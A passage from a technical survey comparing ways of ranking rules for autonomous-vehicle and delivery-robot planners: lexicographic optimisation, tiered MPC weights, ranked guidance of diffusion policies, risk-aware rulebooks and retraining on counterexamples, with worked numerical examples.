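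The standard alternative optimises the top rule, holds that result fixed, then does the same for each rule down the list. Halder and colleagues found that this took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.38 for their own method, and failed to find an acceptable path in 51.3 percent of scenarios. When it did find one, the two methods' paths were nearly identical in quality. Halder and colleagues' implementation of the standard method discards every sample that falls short on a higher rule, so another implementation might fail less often. Their own method is still too slow at 0.38 seconds, because the simulated car replans every 0.2 seconds.

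Halder and colleagues also had to change how a rule measures a violation over time. If the score is the largest distance outside the lane, a car that has already left its lane gets the same score whether it returns at once or stays out, so the score doesn't favor returning. They added a term for how long the violation will continue. In a test where an ambulance came up behind the car, the car left the road and never returned to its lane when the score was based on duration alone. With the combined score, it moved aside and came back quickly.

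### Steep weights in a fast controller

Hajieghrary and colleagues, most of whom work at Torc Robotics, rank rules by giving them very unequal weights. Their method is model predictive control, in which the car plans three seconds ahead, carries out the first tenth of a second and plans again. They sort nine families of rules into four tiers, with weights of 10⁸ for safety, 10⁵ for regulation, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. At each step of the plan, each tier adds a penalty equal to its weight times the square of the largest violation in that tier.

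Because violations are squared, tiny violations of the top tier add very little penalty. Going one millimetre past the road-edge margin adds 100, the same as braking 1 metre per second squared harder than the comfort limit. Going 10 centimetres past it adds a million, the same as speeding by 3.2 metres per second. So the controller will go a millimetre past the margin for a smoother ride, much as a tolerance band would allow, but it will also go 10 centimetres past it to avoid speeding by 4 metres per second. Hajieghrary and colleagues call this a bias towards the priorities and say that it doesn't guarantee them.

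The controller complied with the sixteen safety and legal rules 93.6 percent of the time in 150 scenarios from Waymo's recordings, with simulated traffic that reacted to the car. The recorded human drivers complied 93.7 percent of the time, and two simpler planners 91.8 and 91.5 percent. The median planning time was 28 milliseconds. With the solver capped at 90 milliseconds, the longest run took 104 milliseconds.

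To see whether the tiers mattered, Hajieghrary and colleagues gave all four the same weight. The gap to the human drivers grew from 0.04 percentage points with tiered weights to 0.91 with every weight at 10,000 and 1.03 with every weight at 10⁸. This suggests that the order of the tiers mattered, since larger penalties alone didn't help. The effect is small, however. The 95 percent confidence interval for the tiered controller's gap runs from a deficit of 1.07 points to an advantage of 0.52, which includes both equal-weight results. A separate test on 40 scenarios gives better evidence. When they increased only the ratio between tiers and kept the average stiffness constant, the gap shrank steadily from 1.08 to 0.68 points.

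An equal-weight average over the sixteen rules hides the controller's losses on higher-ranked rules, which a ranking would expose. The controller did worse than the humans on staying off surfaces that a car shouldn't cross, by 2.9 points, and on staying in the drivable area, by 2.1. It did better on following distance, by 2.6, and on side clearance, by 1.9. The rulebook behind the evaluation ranks the two surface rules well above the two distance rules, but in the average the gains cancel the losses, so the controller looks level with human driving overall. The losses occurred mostly in the hardest scenarios, where the controller strayed furthest from the recorded path.

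### Steering a policy without retraining it

Both of these planners replace training with an optimiser that works from explicit rules. Jia and How instead keep the trained policy and adjust the paths it produces, without changing its parameters. Their method works on policies that produce a path by refining random noise over several steps.

The adjustment uses two costs in a fixed order. For the delivery robot, the top cost is the risk of meeting a step it can't climb, and the lower cost is driving on lawns. The method moves each path in the direction that reduces the lawn cost fastest, unless that would fail to bring the risk down by a required amount. In that case it adds the smallest correction that does. If f is the lawn cost, g the risk and φ the required decrease, the direction is ∇f + λ∇g with

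λ = max((φ − ∇f·∇g) / |∇g|², 0).

The path moves against this direction, as in ordinary gradient descent. If ∇g is (1, 0), φ is 0.5 and ∇f is (−1, 2), reducing the lawn cost alone would raise the risk. The formula gives λ = 1.5 and a direction of (0.5, 2), which lowers both costs. At another spot, where the lawn gradient is (−10, 2) and ∇g and φ are the same, λ rises to 10.5 and the direction is again (0.5, 2). Keeping the weight at 1.5 there would give (−8.5, 2) and raise the risk. The formula guarantees a lower risk only for small moves, because the gradients describe the costs only near the current path.

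After the adjustment, the robot picks one of 16 candidate paths by comparing them on risk, then lawn, then progress, with a tolerance at each level. Jia and How tested this on 60 simulated deliveries and repeated the whole set three times. They chose the addresses so that most direct routes crossed a lawn or a step that was too high, while a usable pavement route always existed. They also tuned a weighted sum over 12 settings and ran the best three, one of which appears here:

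| Method | Goals reached, of 60 | Metres on lawn | Trips without lawn | Stuck at a step | Metres driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 44.3 | 9.24 | 17.3 | 12.0 | 27.2 |
| Ranked choice of path only | 48.0 | 7.01 | 23.3 | 9.0 | 27.2 |
| Weighted sum | 50.7 | 6.34 | 23.0 | 5.7 | 27.7 |
| Ranked adjustment and choice | 56.0 | 2.60 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 36.9 |

The full method kept the robot off the lawn on about twice as many trips as the weighted sum did, but it drove about 9 metres farther per trip. Choosing among the policy's own paths helped much less, since a ranking can't pick a path the policy didn't propose. The three best weighted sums gave the lawn cost 25 to 100 times the weight of the risk, even though the lawn had lower priority, so weights are a poor guide to priority when the costs have different scales.

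The ranked method's advantage disappeared when the costs were similar in size across tasks. On tasks in which a robot arm moves objects, a weighted sum with a tuned weight did as well as the ranked method. In a separate test with a rod moving between obstacles, both reached the same best performance, but the ranked method did so with its parameter anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000, while the weighted sum needed a weight near 1. Much of the practical benefit of ranking may therefore be that it requires less tuning.

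Driving is closer to the delivery case, because trips and traffic vary widely. But Jia and How tested robots rather than cars, and ranked only two costs when adjusting the paths. Three of the 180 deliveries also failed because the adjustment led the robot off the pavement into a low-cost area, and it couldn't climb back. A car that leaves its lane to avoid an obstacle could similarly get stuck beside a line of traffic.

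### Ranking risks instead of outcomes

All these methods score a planned path as if the planner could predict what other road users will do. But each path can lead to a range of outcomes, and Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks reduce that range to one number per rule before applying the ranking. The designer chooses a risk measure for each rule, and common measures can order the same paths differently even under a single rule.

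Suppose the collision rule scores a collision by the square of the impact speed. One path has a 0.1 percent chance of a crash at 15 metres per second, and another has a 10 percent chance of a bump at 1.5 metres per second.

| Risk measure | Rare crash | Frequent bump | Worse path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.225 | 0.225 | tie |
| Worst case | 225 | 2.25 | rare crash |
| Value at risk, 95% | 0 | 2.25 | frequent bump |
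| Conditional value at risk, 95% | 4.5 | 2.25 | rare crash |

Value at risk is the score that the path stays at or below with 95 percent probability, so the crash does not affect it. Conditional value at risk is the average over the worst 5 percent of outcomes, so it reflects both the crash's probability and its severity.

In Wongpiromsarn's example of the car passing pedestrians, the choice of risk measure determines whether slowing gently is better than keeping speed. Slowing makes a collision more likely but lowers its score from 225 to 175. Keeping speed has the better average score (0.225 against 1.75), while slowing has the better worst case. Slowing is also better under conditional value at risk, but only if the measure covers about the worst 0.13 percent of outcomes or fewer. Slowing is the best of the four options if the designer uses the worst case and sets the highest acceptable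 score anywhere from 175 up to 225. That would mean accepting an impact with a pedestrian at 13 metres per second, which is hard to defend.

Comparing a rare collision with a frequent lane departure is harder still, because it involves two rules. Moving a metre sideways certainly breaks the lane rule, while staying in the lane at the same speed carries a small risk of a collision. If the collision rule has no tolerance, moving over ranks higher however small that risk is. With a tolerance of 0.1 percent, the car would stay in its lane at a risk of 0.1 percent but have to leave it at 0.11 percent.

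A tolerance for each encounter also does little to limit the total risk from a whole fleet. If a car accepts a 0.1 percent risk every time it passes pedestrians, the chance of at least one collision over 1,000 encounters is 63 percent. A regulator would probably set the limit per kilometre or per year. The designer would then have to divide it among encounters that nobody can count in advance, and the rulebook has no rule for doing this.

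*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* addresses the separate problem of finding the best policy under such a rulebook. Its algorithm describes a policy by a list of adjustable numbers and divides the space of possible values into boxes. It measures the risk at the centre of a box and assumes a known limit on how fast risk can change as the numbers change. If the limit is 2 and no point in the box is more than 0.1 from the centre, a measured risk of 0.5 means that every policy in the box has a risk between 0.3 and 0.7. If the algorithm has already found a policy with a risk of 0.25 and the threshold is 0.2, it can discard the box. It works through the rules from highest to lowest priority, keeps the boxes that might still contain the best policy, and can stop at any time with a bound on how far its answer is from the best.

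This method suits a planner with a few settings, such as a following distance and a braking limit. Cutting each setting's range into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two settings and 10 billion for ten, although discarding boxes early avoids much of the work of checking them. A neural network has far too many parameters for the method, and the limit on how fast the network's risk can change is rarely known. The method could still tune a small layer of settings around a trained planner.

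### Retraining on counterexamples

Retraining a learned planner on the failures that a ranked search finds could also teach it the ranking. The ranked falsification studies described in earlier sections don't retrain a planner on its counterexamples and then retest it, so they give no evidence about whether this works.

An imitation learner needs good drives to copy, and a counterexample is a bad one, so it isn't enough to train on alone. An engineer could restart the simulation shortly before the failure, generate many alternative paths and use the rulebook to pick the best one as the new demonstration. A planner that learns from rewards can practise directly in the failing scenarios. But if its reward is still a weighted sum, more practice will only make it better at the same trade-offs, so the reward has to change too.

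The engineer must also rank the rules before judging the retrained planner. Suppose retraining cuts collisions from 5 percent of runs to 1 percent but raises needless lane crossings from 10 percent to 30 percent. This is a clear improvement under a rulebook that ranks collisions first, but the sum of the two percentages rises from 15 to 31. Retraining on rare crashes can also make a planner too timid, which would hardly affect its evaluation under a rulebook that ranks progress last.

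A fairer test would run the planner from before and after retraining on the same fixed set of new parameter values, drawn from a Halton sequence, and compare the two versions rule by rule, starting with the highest-ranked rule. Replaying the stored counterexamples would not be fair, because the planner may have learned those particular situations. A second search with the same active sampler would give the two versions different runs, as happened with the two ScenicRules agents. After the comparison, a new ranked search could look for failures that the retraining introduced.
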